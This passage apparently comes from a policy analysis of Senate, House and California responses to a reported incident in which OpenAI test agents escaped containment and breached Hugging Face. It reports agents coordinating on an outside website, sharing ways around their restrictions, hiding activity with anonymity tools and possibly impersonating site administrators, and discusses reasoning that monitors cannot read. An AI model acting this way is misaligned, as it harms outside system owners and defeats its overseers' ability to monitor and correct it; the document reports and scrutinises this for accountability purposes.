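Hobbhahn also warned that people may soon be unable to read a model's reasoning. When Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far away this was, Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." He said researchers studying an OpenAI model last year had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand. Other AI models might learn to translate it, but he called that "a very brittle solution". This matters for OpenAI's promised safeguards because the company relies mainly on monitors that read its agents' written reasoning.

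Hawley had asked in his letter what might happen if agents attacked utilities. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, described a real attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker toward the network that controls the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

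The example shows that AI can help someone attack a utility, but it is weak evidence that an agent would do so on its own, because the attacker was human. Gaudette's warning that many small US utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks applies whether the attacker is a person using AI or an agent acting on its own.

### Hawley's liability bill

According to Roll Call, Hawley's planned bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Hawley told the hearing that AI agents are products and that companies that make them recklessly and cause significant harm should pay.

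The bill would fit the facts of the breach better than Hawley's earlier product liability proposal, but a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI's mistakes were in design, deployment or both, because OpenAI built the agents and also ran the test. A victim would also still have to prove recklessness, which depends on records that OpenAI holds. Neither Hawley's investigation nor his bill gives outsiders an easy way to get those records.

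Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit criminal cases, because lawmakers wrote hacking laws with human offenders in mind. He urged them to consider strict liability. In Liu's account, Ohm proposed it for agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face breach caused none of these, so Hugging Face would still have to rely on existing law or on a rule like Hawley's.

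### The political response

Hawley lacked his party's support. Most of the subcommittee's other Republicans stressed competition with China, according to Roll Call. Joni Ernst of Iowa wanted stronger safeguards but opposed a pause, arguing that China would not pause too. Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked.

The Trump administration also preferred voluntary measures. On September 29, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met privately with AI executives, and the White House announced that the executives had signed a commitment to certain safety values. Trump called the commitment "morally binding".

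These divisions matter less for issuing a subpoena than for enforcing one. Hawley could issue one without a vote as long as the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Andy Kim of New Jersey, did not object. Kim had little reason to object to a subpoena for OpenAI's records. He told the hearing that Congress could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments, and he worried that many incidents with AI agents may never become public.

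A lawsuit to enforce a subpoena would need a vote of the full Senate. The Senate voted unanimously for such a lawsuit against the head of Backpage, but it would probably be more divided over an AI company that many Republicans see as important to competition with China.

On the day of Hawley's letter, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Before the hearing report appeared, its spokesperson told the press that the company wanted legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". OpenAI may well mean this, but it is also more comfortable debating future law than answering questions about who restarted the tests in July.

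Public Citizen, the advocacy group that published the July open letter to Congress, welcomed Hawley's investigation as an important step but "only a start", according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026). The group also wanted binding rules.

### Blumenthal's seven questions

Blumenthal wrote to Altman on the same day as Hawley and asked for answers by September 24, a week before Hawley's deadline. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* describes the senders of the September 9 letters as members of the same subcommittee, but Blumenthal belongs to the minority party and could not have issued a subpoena himself. There is no known public reply to him either.

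In a public letter, Blumenthal asked OpenAI for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorized. He quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" there. If the employee is right, the list could be long, and it would show whether OpenAI had treated such escapes as routine before July.

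He also wanted a list of every website and other channel the agents had used to coordinate, and an explanation of how OpenAI had missed nearly 20,000 posts on the abandoned German site. According to Blumenthal, the researchers who found the posts reported that agents may have tried to impersonate the site's administrators. The agents had also shared ways around their restrictions and used anonymity tools to hide their activity.

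People outside OpenAI soon found signs that more sites had been affected, which makes the company's own list of incidents harder to trust. The sites' owners had no part in OpenAI's tests, so the discoveries also widened the problem that Hawley was investigating.

Blumenthal's sixth question could matter most to the charge of recklessness. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about the German site by June and took steps to block access to it. Blumenthal asked when OpenAI learned that its agents might be using other sites, and why it had not disclosed this.

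If someone at OpenAI had already blocked agents from an outside website, the company would find it harder to argue that its staff saw a danger only to its own systems. Anyone disputing that argument would still have to show that the people who restarted the tests in July knew about the block.

Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood Research anything they requested for their outside investigation, and whether they had received unrestricted logs for the whole period of the agents' misbehavior. The investigators' report had largely answered both questions, so OpenAI's answers would mainly add its reasons.

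Two of the seven questions were about GPT-6 Astra. Blumenthal asked how the company had assessed the effect of "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" on its ability to oversee the model. Both terms refer to a model repeating parts of its computation internally, without writing out the steps. Such a model may do more of its reasoning where no monitor can read it.

Blumenthal also asked why, within weeks of the breach, OpenAI had released a model it knew was harder to monitor. He had already written that the company appeared to put performance and profit first. OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as better safeguards elsewhere, and its internal assessments would be the best evidence of how it weighed the risk. Press accounts of Hawley's letter do not mention Astra, so Blumenthal's questions could reveal information about current products that an inquiry into July's events would miss.

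Finally, Blumenthal asked when the Safety and Security Committee, which advises OpenAI's board on critical safety decisions, learned of the breaches. He also asked whether the company had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations. A rejected recommendation about testing or monitoring would be strong evidence that OpenAI's leaders knew of a risk.

*Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), from Senator Blumenthal's office, presents the letter as an argument for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Hawley introduced last year. The bill would require developers to submit information about advanced AI systems to the Department of Energy before deploying them, so senators would not have to request such information by letter. The department would also collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control. Blumenthal again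 urged support for the bill at the September 30 hearing.

### Van Hollen's request for federal access

On September 10, Van Hollen asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information they could use to assess the safety and risks of OpenAI's models. According to ABC News, he cited the attack on Hugging Face.

Unlike Hawley's staff, the agencies had specialists who could judge whether OpenAI's repairs would stop another escape. The agencies could also warn other organizations about an attack method without publishing it, and keep monitoring new models after the July breach had been resolved.

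Their assessments would be less useful for identifying who was responsible, because technical information about a model would not show who had ignored a warning. Van Hollen's request might also have produced nothing the public could see. OpenAI's statement responding to both senators neither accepted nor refused the request.

### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had subpoena power, which the senators and House members either lacked or had not used. His office opened a formal investigation into the breach in September, and the California Department of Justice announced the subpoena at the end of the month in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta was seeking more details about the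 security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

The subpoena was part of a wider investigation into incidents caused by OpenAI and its models, so Bonta could consider July's breach alongside other incidents. OpenAI was also disclosing more rogue activity by its agents at the time. Bonta could ask a judge to enforce his demand without first persuading the Senate, as Hawley would have had to do.

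Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. He said the company's lack of safeguards had led to the breach, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The lawsuit came about seven weeks after his subpoena, whereas the Senate took about 10 months just to get a court order in the Backpage case.

The lawsuit could produce more evidence than Hawley's letter. In a civil case, each side can normally demand the other's relevant documents and question its witnesses under oath before trial. If OpenAI withholds a message about the July restart, it has to give the court a legal reason. The court can also decide whether OpenAI broke the law, while a Senate subcommittee can only investigate and recommend.

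The public may have to wait, however, because courts often let companies keep sensitive records secret during a case, and a settlement could end the case before trial. The lawsuit also gives OpenAI a reason to tell Hawley less, because California's lawyers could use anything it says to him.

On September 29, before California sued, a private group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed a case in a California court, alleging that OpenAI had violated the state's computer-access law. The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission, and it asked for no damages. Liu cites a WIRED report in which OpenAI called the case "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

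The group may struggle to show it has the right to sue, because the law mainly lets the owners of affected computers bring cases, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers. An attorney general does not have to be a victim to enforce state law, so Bonta's lawsuit has a better chance of reaching the question of what OpenAI did wrong.

Duball mentions reports at the end of September that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an investigation into OpenAI and other AI developers. Ohm had said at Hawley's hearing that the commission's authority over unfair and deceptive practices could be one way to hold such companies accountable. The commission can compel a company to produce documents, and its investigation would continue whether or not Hawley kept his chairmanship.

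### The House Democrats' October letter

On October 29, 20 House Democrats, including Casar, wrote to Altman about three researchers whom OpenAI had fired. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the members sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13. There is no known public reply.

The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the outside investigation with two others. Blumenthal had cited a post from Korbak's X account as his source for OpenAI's disclosure that Astra was harder to monitor.

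OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. The disappearing messages don't show which account is true, because people use them both to hide leaks and to keep ordinary conversations private. The members asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them.

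Whichever account is right, the firings could discourage other employees from speaking to outsiders. That would hurt Hawley's investigation, since employees could tell him which records to ask for and whether OpenAI had left any out. The members asked whether the company had fired anyone else who raised safety concerns or spoke to a safety group or oversight body. They also wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, which Hawley could not compel him to do with a subpoena, although he could subpoena documents.

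In the letter's most important allegation, the members cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

If the reported exchange is accurate, it considerably strengthens Hawley's charge. It suggests that senior executives knew of a danger before July and that commercial pressure affected the company's testing, neither of which the August report had shown. It also concerns the precaution that OpenAI later said would have caught the agents in time.

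The exchange does not prove that the executives expected an attack on another company, and the warning came too early to concern the July restart. The members relied on a newspaper's account of the exchange. The original messages or notes would show how specific the warning was and who received it. According to Constantin, the members complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its August 31 reply to Casar, even though House Democrats had asked that month whether anyone had raised the risk.

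The members also wrote that OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. This was broader than the pause in reinforcement learning that the company described in August. They asked OpenAI to keep the pause until there was independent oversight.

Their condition was clearer than anything OpenAI had offered in August. But it could leave the company waiting indefinitely, because Congress had not created an independent overseer and the Democrats who signed the letter lacked the votes to create one.

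On the day of the letter, OpenAI reported that when it replayed the events of the Hugging Face breach, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. An independent overseer could give the monitors a harder test by using misbehavior that OpenAI had not seen before.
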